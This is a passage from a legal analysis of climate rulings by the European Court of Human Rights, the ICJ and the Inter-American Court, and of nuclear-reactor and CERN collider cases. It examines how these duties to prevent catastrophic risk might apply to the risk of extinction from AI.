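Most of the court's earlier environmental cases concerned one source of pollution, such as a steelworks, and the people living near it. Greenhouse gases come from almost everything people do, CO2 is not toxic at ordinary concentrations, and the damage follows through a long chain of events. The court therefore divided causation into four questions:

- whether greenhouse gas emissions cause climate change;
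- whether the effects of climate change, or the risk of them, impair people's enjoyment of human rights;
- whether a particular person's harm, or risk of harm, is linked to what a state did or failed to do;
- whether one state is responsible when many contribute.

The court answered the first two questions from the scientific evidence, especially IPCC reports. On the third, it required only that the authorities had neglected reasonable measures with "a real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, instead of the usual proof that the harm would not have occurred but for the state's failure. The court had already applied this standard in 2014, for example, when it held Ireland responsible for failing to protect a schoolgirl from sexual abuse by a teacher.

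Switzerland argued that a small country cannot do much about a global problem. The court replied that each state has its own share of responsibility, which depends on its capabilities, and cannot evade that share by pointing to other states. The Karlsruhe court had rejected the same argument from Germany.

Before it turned to Switzerland's conduct, the court took several points "as a matter of fact". There are sufficiently reliable indications that human-caused climate change exists and that it seriously threatens human rights, now and in the future. States know this and can take effective measures. The risks should be lower if warming stays within 1.5°C and states act urgently, but the world's current efforts are not sufficient to stay within that limit.

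The court hardly had to weigh evidence to reach these findings. Neither Switzerland nor any of the eight governments that intervened in writing challenged the IPCC's conclusions, and the Swiss government accepted that there was a climate emergency. Much of the rest of the judgment depends on this agreement. A claimant who relied on a danger that experts dispute would first have to prove that the danger is real, which the applicants here did not have to do.

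### What a state must do

The court had long held that a state can breach Article 8 by failing to regulate private industry properly, and that the duty to regulate covers the risks inherent in an activity as well as harm that has already occurred. It drew on those rulings to derive a right to effective protection by the state from serious adverse effects of climate change on "life, health, well-being and quality of life". This right places a duty of protection on the state. Claims based on such a duty failed in *Neubauer* under the lenient test.

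In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the court gave states a wide margin of appreciation in choosing their means of combating climate change, so a government may decide for itself between a carbon tax, building standards and railway subsidies. States have a reduced margin as regards their commitment to combating climate change and the targets they set. The court justified this stricter review by the gravity of the threat, the general consensus on what is at stake, and the states' own commitments to carbon neutrality.

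It then listed what it will examine when it decides whether a state has stayed within its margin. The authorities must have had due regard to the need to:

- set a target date for carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions still to come until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method;
- set intermediate targets and pathways that are capable, in principle, of meeting the overall goal;
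- provide evidence of whether they are meeting these targets;
- keep the targets up to date with due diligence, using the best available evidence;
- act in good time, appropriately and consistently when they draft and implement the rules.

The court assesses a state's conduct as a whole, so a single shortcoming does not necessarily put the state in breach. States must also adapt to the most severe or imminent consequences of climate change, give the public access to the relevant information, and have procedures for taking people's views into account.

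Switzerland fell short on several points. Its CO2 Act of 2011 required a 20% cut in emissions by 2020, although the government had found in 2009 that industrialised countries needed to cut 25 to 40%. Switzerland missed even the 20% target, with an average reduction of about 11% between 2013 and 2020. In June 2021 voters rejected a revised Act in a referendum. Parliament then passed a stopgap for 2021 to 2024, and a new Climate Act set intermediate targets for the years from 2031. When the judges adopted their decision in February 2024, no law regulated the period from 2025 to 2030. The court would not rely on the Climate Act's promise that the government would propose concrete measures "in good time".

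Switzerland had also never calculated a carbon budget, and the government argued that there was no established method for doing so. The court found the German court's reasoning on this point convincing and doubted that any framework could be effective without quantified limits. The association estimated that if the world divided its remaining emissions equally per person, Switzerland could emit another 0.44 gigatonnes of CO2 from 2020 for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, and would use this up by around 2034. The court reported the figure but did not adopt it. It also declined to resolve the dispute over several studies that rated Swiss policy as deficient.

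Both courts found a breach because plans were missing, and neither decided how much the country may emit. The Karlsruhe judges could apply a strict test only because the state itself would later restrict freedom, whereas the Strasbourg judges reviewed the state's duty of protection more strictly without needing such a restriction. The Strasbourg approach is more promising for dangers from private companies, since the claimant does not have to find a law that will later compel the state to restrict anyone's freedom.

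### How far the court said it was going

The court acknowledged in paragraph 421 that climate change may pose "existential risks for humankind" in the longer term, but it drew no special rule from this. It said that action against climate change still involves short-term conflicts, and that weighing them is a matter for democratic decision-making, with courts providing oversight.

In paragraph 422 the court declined to apply its existing environmental case law directly to climate change, because it found the earlier cases too different. It said it would take "some inspiration" from their principles but develop an approach tailored to climate change. This makes the judgment an awkward precedent for other dangers. A claimant can cite it as proof that the court adapts its tests to new kinds of problems, but a government can use the court's own reasoning to object that a climate case is too different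 to decide a case about another danger.

The applicants also relied on the right to life under Article 2. The court discussed in general terms when a climate complaint might meet the required threshold of a "real and imminent" risk to life. In the association's case, it called it "more questionable" whether the Swiss failings had such life-threatening consequences, and unanimously found it unnecessary to decide. It said that its principles under Articles 2 and 8 are very largely similar. But the violation it found concerns health, well-being and quality of life, so anyone who uses the judgment in an argument about extinction has to show why its reasoning extends to mass death.

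The court did not include the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay in preventing serious or irreversible harm, among the duties it listed. Some of the intervening organisations had invoked it. The court cited the article of the UN climate convention that contains the principle, but its paraphrase left out the word "precautionary" and the sentence about scientific uncertainty. It probably did not need the principle, because the main facts were agreed. The omission matters more for dangers that are less well understood. For those, the judgment only repeats the older rule that authorities may act without comprehensive data on every aspect of a problem. That rule permits a state to act under uncertainty but does not establish when it must.

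### Judge Eicke's dissent

Tim Eicke, the British judge, voted against the majority on Article 8. In the opinion annexed to the judgment, he stressed that he shared his colleagues' view of climate change and the need for urgent action, but he disagreed about what an international court may do about it. He thought the majority had created a new right and a new "primary duty" that have no basis in Article 8 or anywhere else in the Convention. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had repeatedly proposed adding a right to a healthy environment, but the member states had not agreed to it, which Eicke took to show that they had left it out deliberately.

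He was equally critical of the rules on who may complain. He could have accepted an exception for associations if no individual could satisfy the ordinary test. But the majority rejected the four women because their evidence was too weak, which implies that other individuals might succeed. It then let an association complain on behalf of people who need not be victims. He thought this created the *actio popularis* that the majority repeatedly claimed to exclude.

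Eicke said he understood the wish for justice between generations. But the Convention has no counterpart to Article 20a, and he saw no basis in it for an enforceable obligation to combat a "future risk" to the applicants, let alone to people who are not before the court. He would have limited the ruling to access to a court, a claim he thought the individual women should also have won, and "at a push" a breach of procedural duties under Article 8.

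He also objected on practical grounds that the court lacks the necessary expertise. Under the UN climate convention, a team of 21 experts from different countries had reviewed an earlier Swiss report, and the latest one ran to 297 pages. He feared, too, that the ruling would give false hope. Authorities might spend their time on lawsuits, and enforcement would be slow because it lies with representatives of the states on which the court had just imposed new obligations.

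The majority can answer some of this. It did not have to evaluate hundreds of pages of climate data to find a breach, because it could rely on a missed target that the government admitted, a period without rules and a budget that nobody had calculated. The task would be harder if the court had to judge whether a state's targets keep up with the best available evidence, as its own list requires. Eicke's objection to the standing of associations is harder to answer. The conditions for standing exclude groups that represent nobody, but they allow an association to complain on behalf of people none of whom could bring the case alone.

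Other commentators have defended the court's attention to future generations. According to the University of Auckland's *What does the European Court of Human Rights’ KlimaSeniorinnen judgment mean for future generations?*, the phrase "intergenerational burden-sharing" is the court's own but echoes the passage in *Neubauer* against shifting the work of cutting emissions onto later generations. The commentary takes the phrase seriously and places the judgment in a growing line of climate decisions that have read fairness between generations into established legal norms. This partly answers Eicke. If the court was interpreting existing rights in light of a widely accepted principle, it did not need a new article, though a principle that guides interpretation is weaker than an enforceable right.

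### Switzerland's response

The European Court of Human Rights did not order Switzerland to adopt any particular measure. According to its press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024), the court considered Switzerland better placed to choose, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments. The association had not claimed damages, and the court awarded it €80,000 for its costs.

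In October 2024, Switzerland told the Committee that it had already done what was necessary. It submitted an "action report", the document for a state that regards a judgment as implemented, instead of an action plan, as Başak Çalı describes in *Watch this space, Take 2* (EJIL: Talk!). The government cited a revised CO2 Act, in force from January 2025, which requires Switzerland to halve its emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 but lets it make up any shortfall through reductions abroad. The government still disputed that it needed a national carbon budget. Environmental organisations replied that it had merely added up the emissions its existing targets would allow. By their calculation, even the most lenient budget compatible with 1.5°C would run out before the end of 2032.

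In March 2025 the Committee asked Switzerland to show that its climate laws relied on a quantification of emissions, "through a carbon budget or otherwise". Çalı called this a landmark decision because the member governments had upheld the court's central requirement. Pranav Ganesan compared the Committee, in a comment on her EJIL: Talk! article, to a teacher who rejects an answer because the student has not shown the working. He doubted that the judgment obliges states to calculate a fair share of the world's remaining emissions, since the court had faulted Switzerland for attempting no quantification at all.

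Six months later the Committee largely accepted the Swiss position. The Council of Europe's *H46-37 Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025) "strongly welcomed" the new legislation and noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". The Committee ended its examination of adaptation measures and procedural safeguards but kept the case open. It asked for updates on how Swiss courts treat climate complaints and invited Switzerland to consider an independent national body to monitor climate policy. Greenpeace Schweiz objected in *Implementation of the KlimaSeniorinnen judgement insufficient* that the country still had no credible CO2 budget compatible with 1.5°C.

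If the September decision is the standard, a state can easily meet the duty to quantify. Any government with yearly targets can add them up and call the total its budget. The total makes the policy easier to criticise, which has some value, but it does not limit how much of the burden the government leaves for later. A fair-share calculation would, but neither the court nor the Committee has insisted on one.

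The Swiss government also rejected the proposal for an independent body and informed the Committee of this on 30 September 2026, according to Boillet and Blattner (2026) in *Death by a Thousand Cuts*. They see the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance that began when the court delivered its judgment. The association and Greenpeace then called for a tougher line against Switzerland, according to Anliker (2026) in *Klima-Urteil*. In early December the Committee decided to continue its supervision, which Anliker (2026) described in *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* as a further rebuke. The Committee asked Switzerland to clarify its intentions and will return to the case by December 2027, according to Blick's *«Aînées pour le climat»* (2026).

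Eicke's prediction of lengthy and uncertain enforcement has so far proved right. More than two and a half years after the applicants obtained a binding ruling that their government had breached human rights, they are still arguing about what it has to do. Swiss law no longer has the gap before 2031 that troubled the court, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to the judgment, because the legislation was already under way when the court ruled.

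### Greenpeace Nordic and the approval of single projects

The court returned to climate change on 28 October 2025 in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*. Two environmental organisations and six individuals challenged licences that Norway had granted in 2016 to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. They complained that the government had not first assessed the emissions from burning the fuel abroad. The court applied its tests from 2024 and ruled the organisations' complaint admissible and the individuals' complaints inadmissible. It found unanimously that Norway had not violated Article 8.

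The reasoning nevertheless gave states a more specific duty than *KlimaSeniorinnen* had. Before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity, it must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive environmental impact assessment, in good faith and based on the best available science. For an oil project, the assessment must cover emissions from burning the fuel, at home and abroad. The state must also check whether the project is compatible with its climate obligations, and consult the public while all options are still open.

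Norway had not breached this duty because a company with an exploration licence needs a second approval before it can extract any oil it finds, and the government had undertaken to assess the emissions from burning the fuel at that stage. A state may therefore let a company take the first step towards a dangerous activity without a full assessment, provided it can still refuse the next step.

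## The 2025 advisory opinions on climate change

*Neubauer* and *KlimaSeniorinnen* each bind a single European state. In the summer of 2025, two international courts published advisory opinions on climate change that addressed many more states. An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from a government or organisation entitled to ask one. The proceedings have no defendant, and the court does not order anyone to do anything.

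In March 2023, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal judicial organ, what states must do to protect the climate "for States and for present and future generations", and what legal consequences they face if they cause significant harm. The court replied on 23 July 2025 with *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. The 14 participating judges agreed on every formal conclusion, although eleven of them added an opinion or declaration, alone or jointly.

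The other opinion, OC-32/25, comes from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in San José, Costa Rica, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights. Chile and Colombia requested the opinion. The court adopted it on 29 May and published it on 3 July, after proceedings with the highest participation in the court's history, according to its press release (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025).

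Unlike judgments, advisory opinions do not bind states. The British government voted for a General Assembly resolution on the Hague opinion and stressed this point in *The UK's explanation of vote on the UN General Assembly resolution*. But much of the opinion describes customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. Those rules already bind states, so a government that rejects the opinion has to argue that the judges misread the law.

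The customary duties matter for AI because they also bind the United States and China, which no claimant can sue in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court or the European Court of Human Rights. But the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither country has given general consent to it.

### The duty to prevent significant harm

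The customary duty goes back to 1941, when an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for damage in the United States caused by fumes from a smelter in British Columbia. In 1949 the International Court of Justice stated the principle more broadly in the *Corfu Channel* case, which concerned mines in Albanian waters that had damaged two British warships and killed dozens of sailors. The court held that no state may knowingly allow "its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

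Later rulings developed an environmental version of the duty. In 1996 the court recognised that states must respect the environment of areas beyond national control. In 2025 it rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct damage from one country to another, like the Canadian fumes, and not a global process with countless sources. It held that a risk of significant harm can come from the combined acts of many states and private companies, even if nobody can work out each one's share.

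A state must act with due diligence, which means doing everything reasonably within its power to prevent the harm, but it does not have to succeed. The court expects states to pass laws and enforce them against private as well as public operators, to assess risks in advance, and sometimes to notify and consult other states. More capable states must do more. Apart from cutting emissions, few of these duties are specific to climate change. A government could also license AI developers, inspect their work and warn other states of the risks.

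The duty also applies before any damage has occurred, provided there is a risk of it. A state that breaches an international obligation must stop the breach even if no one has been harmed, but compensation requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage. Only the obligation to stop would be useful against extinction, since no one would be left to compensate.

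### How much a state must know

Whether a risk is significant depends on its probability and severity combined. A dam above a city may need more care than a ditch that overflows every spring, even if the dam has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of bursting. By this reasoning, a danger to everyone's life could trigger a duty to prevent it even if it were fairly unlikely.

The International Court of Justice called the standard of diligence for climate change "stringent" because the risk is "indisputably established". Participants in the proceedings agreed that the IPCC's reports were the best available science. The court added that states must meet a more demanding standard where generally recognised evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable. Experts disagree too much about extinction from AI for a claimant to rely on this part of the court's reasoning.

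However, states are not allowed to wait for certainty before acting. The court adopted a 2011 finding by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications" of risk. The precautionary principle, which the Strasbourg court had left out of its list of duties, therefore helps determine what due diligence requires. States must also "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to judge how likely and how serious the harm is. This may be the most useful passage in the opinion for a poorly understood danger, because it suggests that a government can breach its duty just by not looking for information about the danger.

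### Intergenerational equity as a guide to interpretation

Intergenerational equity is the idea that people alive today owe fairness to those who come later. The judges described present generations as "trustees of humanity" who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on. They called the principle's relevance to climate obligations "undisputable", noting that the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement both mention it.

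In paragraph 157, the judges held that intergenerational equity guides the interpretation of rules that already apply, "without displacing or exceeding the limits of the applicable law". They did not treat it as a separate duty. Suppose the law requires a town to keep its bridges safe. Fairness to later residents may be a reason to repair a bridge with steel that lasts fifty years instead of timber that rots in ten, but it does not oblige the town to build a bridge where the law requires none.

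Governments must therefore take the interests of future generations into account when deciding how to meet their existing obligations. Fry, Tuvalu's ambassador for climate change, points out that the court's principles of equity apply even to countries outside the climate treaties. This has some practical importance because the United States announced its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2025.

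The General Assembly had also asked about the legal consequences for "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations". The court replied only that the particular treaty determines whether individuals can bring a claim. Its vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, criticised this in a separate opinion. According to a working paper on the opinion by Foster, an international lawyer, Sebutinde thought her colleagues should have affirmed that states owe obligations under customary law to future generations too. The International Law Blog's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations* (2026) considers her criticism justified, not least because the human rights courts in Strasbourg and San José had both dealt with the subject in detail.

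Foster is less troubled by the omission. She thinks the court could still hold that the duty of prevention protects future generations, and perhaps that it forbids "manifestly excessive adverse impacts" on their interests. That would go further than the Strasbourg court's idea of intergenerational burden-sharing, which only shapes duties owed to people alive now.

The court's reasoning has a further gap when applied to extinction. A trustee must look after property for the next beneficiary, and the court assumed there would be one. It had no reason to ask whether the living also owe it to humanity to ensure that later generations exist.

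### "Urgent and existential threat"

The best-known phrase of the Hague opinion is in paragraph 73, under the heading "Relevant scientific background". There the court lists melting ice sheets, floods, hurricanes, the loss of species, heat-related illness and the spread of disease, and concludes that these consequences "underscore the urgent and existential threat posed by climate change". The paragraph mentions the extinction of "certain species" but not of humans.

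"Existential" had a narrower meaning for small island states, which told the court that rising seas threatened their existence as states. The judges answered that a state does not necessarily cease to exist when it loses one of its constituent elements.

The word "existential" appears again in paragraph 456, just before the formal conclusions, which do not use it. There the judges describe climate change as an "existential problem of planetary proportions" that endangers all forms of life, and say that international law has an "important but ultimately limited role" in solving it.

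The court therefore did not create a category of existential threats with its own rules. The seriousness of climate change was one reason for the stringent standard of diligence, but the court based its assessment of that seriousness on the IPCC's findings. Quoting the phrase in an argument about AI shows only that judges will use such language about a danger they regard as proven.

### Future generations in the Inter-American opinion

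The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in several respects. According to the official summary of its *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), the right to a healthy environment is both individual and collective. Pollution can violate an individual's right, for instance by damaging their health. As a collective right, it is "a universal value owed to both present and future generations". The court also derived a new right to a healthy climate from the right to a healthy environment.

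The phrase "owed to" is stronger than anything in the Hague opinion, and it differs from the German position, under which the state has only an objective duty towards the unborn. But a value owed to future generations as a group is not the same as a right held by a particular unborn person, and the passage does not specify who could enforce it for them.

The court requires states to act with "enhanced due diligence" in the climate emergency, a requirement that Celorio (2025) regards as historic in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*. States must assess the risks in depth, take ambitious measures to avoid the worst climate scenarios, monitor the results and supervise companies' own due diligence. If a government weakens its climate policy in a way that harms human rights, it must show that the step was exceptional, necessary and proportionate.

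The opinion also gives more protection to people abroad. If damage that originates in one state violates the rights of people in another, those people fall under the first state's jurisdiction, as long as there is a causal link. The Strasbourg court had rejected this reasoning for emissions in the Portuguese case. The difference could be considerable for AI, since a system that one country fails to control may do most of its damage elsewhere.

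AIDA, an environmental law organisation that welcomed the ruling, says it has "authoritative interpretive value" for every member of the Organization of American States (AIDA's *Opinión Consultiva 32*). The judges said that all members should take their interpretation into account. The United States is a member but has never ratified the American Convention.

### A peremptory norm against irreversible damage

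In the boldest part of OC-32/25, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognized a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*) against conduct that does irreversible harm to the "vital equilibrium" of the ecosystems on which the survival of present and future generations depends. States cannot set aside peremptory norms, even by a treaty between them. The standard examples are the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture.

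The argument starts from scientific evidence that irreversible damage is changing the equilibrium of conditions that living things need, to the point of "consequences of existential proportions". Those conditions keep the planet habitable, and every human right depends on a habitable planet, including the rights that existing peremptory norms protect. International law would therefore undermine those rights if it did not categorically prohibit the destruction of this equilibrium. The judges then applied the principle of effectiveness, which holds that courts should interpret legal rules so that the rules achieve their purpose, and concluded that the obligation to preserve the equilibrium must itself be peremptory.

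It is not obvious whether this reasoning rests on the environment or on human survival. The prohibition itself is environmental, and the summary ends by describing it as one against "massive and irreversible damage to the environment". The same opinion recognises nature as a holder of rights, so the judges did not value ecosystems only for their usefulness to people. But their reason for making the prohibition peremptory is about people, since human rights would be worthless without the equilibrium.

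The reason for the norm and its wording can cover different cases. A pathogen that killed every human being but left the forests and oceans intact would fall within the reason but outside the wording. Conversely, an ecosystem could collapse permanently while humanity survived, with great suffering, in what remained. A lawyer who wanted to extend the norm to extinction by AI would have to rely on the reason and ask the court to widen the wording. That request would have some chance of success, since a dead person can exercise no rights, whereas someone on a badly damaged planet may still exercise some.

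The reasoning is open to serious objections, though. Human rights depend on many things, including food supplies, public order and working courts, and not every rule that protects these things can be peremptory. Also, the usual test, set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is whether the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognises that no derogation from the norm is allowed. The court's summary instead argues mainly from what the legal system logically requires.

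Even a wider norm might not cover AI development. The Inter-American Court prohibits conduct that causes irreversible harm, and scientists can observe climate harm accumulating. Training a powerful AI system creates at most a risk, and the size of that risk is disputed. The norm would forbid such training only if it covered risking humanity's survival as well as ending it. The International Court of Justice's duty of prevention is less dramatic but expressly covers risk.

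The judges of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights did not agree on every point. IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement* (2026) covers both concurring and partially dissenting opinions. The International Court of Justice cited OC-32/25 two months later but did not take up the idea. It held that states owe their climate obligations *erga omnes*, to the international community as a whole, so any state may demand that another stop a breach, even if it has suffered no damage itself. *Erga omnes* status does not prevent a later treaty from overriding the obligations.

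### Climate treaties and general law

Part of the Hague opinion depends entirely on the climate treaties. The 1.5°C goal and the duty to prepare national climate plans both come from the Paris Agreement. Each plan must reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", and together the plans must be capable of meeting the goal. No treaty sets a comparable limit for AI, so this part of the opinion does not apply to it.

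The duty of prevention does not depend on those treaties. The court rejected several governments' argument that the climate treaties displaced all other rules. But it used the treaties to help determine what the duty requires, so a state that fully complies with them probably also satisfies most of what customary law requires. Without a treaty, judges have much less to measure a government against. Non-binding standards could fill part of the gap, since the court said that they may also help to show what diligence requires.

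The court described this as a duty to protect the environment, which makes it harder to apply to AI. AI could cause extinction without damaging the environment, and people could lose control of it without any physical damage at all. The older rule from *Corfu Channel* is wider, because it concerns the rights of other states in general. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on hazardous activities that cover harm to people and property, but only when the harm comes from an activity's physical consequences. The articles would therefore fit an escaped pathogen better than software that takes over another country's payment system.

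The duty to cooperate has a similar limit. The customary rule the court confirmed was a duty to cooperate "for the protection of the environment", although the court traced it partly to the UN Charter, whose aim of solving international problems together is not confined to the environment. The court held that states need not conclude treaties but must make good-faith efforts to find "appropriate forms" of collective action. If the duty extended to AI, it would oblige governments at least to negotiate seriously about the red lines that Türk has called for.

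The human rights part of the opinion is the easiest to extend to other dangers. The International Court of Justice reasoned that people cannot fully enjoy their rights unless states protect the climate, so states must take the necessary measures, which may include regulating private companies. The same reasoning could apply to any danger that threatens those rights on a large scale, and the court observed that human rights "are not limited to specific fields of activity". The court did not say how strictly judges should review a government's response to a danger that scientists disagree about.

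## Courts on reactor accidents and the Large Hadron Collider

Judges had dealt with disputed risks of catastrophe long before the climate cases. People in Germany and Switzerland went to court over the risk of serious accidents at nuclear reactors. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, asked German and American judges to stop it because they feared it could destroy the Earth. The risks in these cases resemble those from AI more than climate change does. Greenhouse gases come from everyone and do damage that scientists can already measure, whereas a reactor or a collider is a single technology that its operators expect to work safely but that might conceivably fail with terrible results.

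None of the claimants won, but they lost for different reasons, and some of the standards the judges set out would help a claimant with better evidence.

### Kalkar and residual risk

In December 1972 the German authorities issued a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. Fast breeders are designed to produce more plutonium than they use. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A local court dismissed his claim, but the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology. The Atomic Energy Act required only that operators take every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The judges referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

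In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Bundesverfassungsgericht upheld the Atomic Energy Act. It held that only parliament may decide whether the country uses nuclear power, because the decision has far-reaching effects on people's freedom and living conditions. The court found that parliament had made that decision by passing the Act, which also covered fast breeder reactors, and did not have to declare separately that it accepted the risks.

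The court also defended the Act's vague wording. A law can require operators to follow generally recognised technical rules, which are easy to identify but lag behind new technology. A stricter law can refer to the state of the art. The Atomic Energy Act was stricter still, because it referred to existing scientific knowledge. The required precautions increase as scientists learn more, without any amendment to the Act. The court called this a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" and thought rigid rules would make people less safe. But officials, and judges if someone sues, have to work out what the law requires at any given time.

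Because nobody can prove that a reactor will never have an accident, the Act allowed the authorities to license one even if they could not rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and lower still the worse the consequences would be. The court held that all citizens must bear the uncertainty that always remains beyond the limits of practical reason, which German lawyers call the residual risk, as part of living in a technological society. The court did not express the limit as a number. Roughly, a danger falls into the residual risk when people who know the science can give no good reason to expect it but cannot prove that it will never happen.

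The court said that parliament may have to reconsider the original decision if unforeseen developments cast doubt on it. Where reasonable doubts are possible, all branches of the state must make every effort to recognise dangers in time. The same court took up this idea in *Neubauer* when it described the duty of protection as forward-looking. But in 1978 the judges would not predict what fast breeders might do to society. Kalkar was a prototype, and a decision on industrial use was not due before the 1990s. The judges wrote that "only the future will show" whether the technology was useful or harmful, and that until then the responsibility lay with politicians.

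Parliament examined the risk itself through an inquiry commission on whether the reactor should start up. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982) contains the commission's recommendation, a dissenting recommendation from a minority of members, and a chapter on how to define and quantify risk. The reactor never went into operation.

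### Two Swiss reactors and the requirement of imminent danger

In Switzerland, the government decided whether a nuclear power station could keep running, and nobody could appeal its decision to a court. In 1990 the operator of the Mühleberg plant, near Bern, applied to extend its licence indefinitely and to produce 10% more power. More than 28,000 people objected, most of them from Germany and Austria. In December 1992 the government rejected all the objections, extended the licence for ten years and allowed the increase.

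Ten people who lived four to five kilometres from the plant took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. They complained under Article 6 of the Convention that no independent court had been able to examine whether the reactor was unsafe, but they did not ask the judges to find that it was. Article 6 guarantees access to a court only if the outcome of the proceedings is "directly decisive" for a right the person has under national law.

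In *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights held by twelve votes to eight that the connection between the licence and the residents' rights was "too tenuous and remote" for Article 6 to apply. The majority accepted that Swiss law gave the residents a right to protection of their physical integrity, that the dispute was genuine, and that its technical complexity did not exclude it from Article 6. To establish a close enough connection, however, the residents had to prove a serious danger to themselves that was also "specific and, above all, imminent", and the majority found that they had not.

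Judge Pettiti, joined by six colleagues, asked in his dissent whether the local population had to be irradiated before it could go to court. He pointed out that the authorities had given iodine tablets in advance only to people in the zone closest to the plant, which suggested they were preparing for accidents that would affect these people in particular. He also thought the majority had confused a government's policy choice to use nuclear power with the question of whether a particular plant meets the legal safety conditions, which a court can examine. Judge Foighel dissented separately on the same ground.

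Three years later the court decided an almost identical case about Beznau II, a reactor in the canton of Aargau. This time the residents had a detailed report by the Institute for Applied Ecology in Darmstadt, which found serious flaws in the plant's safety systems compared with more modern reactors, including in its emergency cooling and power supply and its protection against fire and plane crashes. The residents also asked the court to drop the requirement of imminent danger for Article 6. They argued that if they had to prove an imminent accident to get a hearing, they would have to win their case before a court would look at it.

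In *Case of Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held by twelve votes to five that the new report did not show a specific and imminent danger either. Swiss safety bodies independent of the operator had assessed the plant, and international inspectors had been largely positive about it. The majority also thought the residents were really objecting to nuclear power in general, since many of their arguments applied to every reactor. It considered how best to regulate nuclear power "a policy decision for each Contracting State", to be taken democratically. In 1990, Swiss voters had rejected a proposal to phase out nuclear power.

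The five dissenters considered it "virtually impossible" to prove imminent danger from an inherently dangerous installation, because past catastrophes had been unforeseeable or at least unforeseen. They also noted that the Strasbourg judges had evaluated technical evidence themselves, like a court of first instance, because no Swiss court had been allowed to.

The dissenters have the better argument on access to a court. A hearing would not have required Switzerland to close the plants, and a national court could have appointed experts to examine the alleged defects. The majority's concern about policy is stronger when a claimant asks judges to ban a technology altogether. The association in *KlimaSeniorinnen* did win on access to a court, but under rules the European Court had developed for climate change.

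### The complaint that a collider would destroy the Earth

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs the Large Hadron Collider in a 27-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel about 100 metres underground. The collider accelerates two beams of protons almost to the speed of light and smashes them together so that physicists can study the results. Under one theory of gravity, collisions at these energies might create microscopic black holes. Some critics feared that such a black hole could keep absorbing the matter around it until it had consumed the planet.

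In 2008 a German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, asked the administrative court in Cologne for an urgent order. She said that in the worst case the Earth had less than five years left. CERN has immunity from the courts of its member states, so she directed her claim at Germany, one of 20 members at the time. She wanted the government to use its powers under international law to have the Large Hadron Collider's collision energy limited to a level that older accelerators had already reached.

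The German parliament's research service had already examined the possible danger from black holes in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008), a paper by a physicist on its staff. Lübbert revised it on 5 September, three days before the Cologne court refused the order. The woman also lost on appeal and complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that Germany was failing to protect her life and health.

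Scientists had given several reasons why the experiments were safe, and the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) summarised them in its order of 18 February:

- It was uncertain whether the collider would produce any black holes at all.
- If it did, they would evaporate immediately by giving off what physicists call Hawking radiation.
- Even if they were stable, cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the Earth's atmosphere without doing harm.
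- If such black holes could destroy celestial bodies, white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, could not exist.

According to a German brochure on the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's website, people would have to run about a million colliders like the Large Hadron Collider to match the number of collisions that cosmic rays have caused on Earth over several billion years.

### Why the size of the harm was not enough

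The Karlsruhe judges first set out standards that were fairly favourable to the woman. The greater the possible harm to life or health, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. Judged by the current state of science and technology, it must be practically excluded that a scientific project will cause an event of "apocalyptic" proportions. The state must take precautions against a catastrophe if there is a comprehensible way it could happen and scientists either discuss this possibility or cannot completely rule it out. If the state itself helps create the risk, it must stop.

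The court nevertheless found the complaint inadmissible. The woman had argued that Germany must act against the experiments until somebody refuted the warnings by observation. The judges replied that the state must use the available sources of knowledge and analyse the risk properly, but does not have to disprove every warning. A claimant must first show that there is a danger, because otherwise officials could not tell relevant warnings from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies".

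The judges did not consider a general distrust of the laws of physics a reasonable doubt. Someone who questions an established theory in an advanced science must address the evidence against their own view at a professional level. The woman had added her own ideas about an "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", which she admitted nobody had published or worked out even in outline. She also could not show that the experiments were dangerous by pointing to the disaster she expected from them. If courts accepted warnings that nobody could test independently, people could stop any research project by inventing a disaster to fit it.

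The woman could not make up for this by pointing out that the whole Earth was at stake. According to a news agency report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), she had been "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". The court held that the extent of the damage obliges the state to act only if there is a substantiated warning. Otherwise, people could strengthen an unsupported claim just by predicting a larger disaster.

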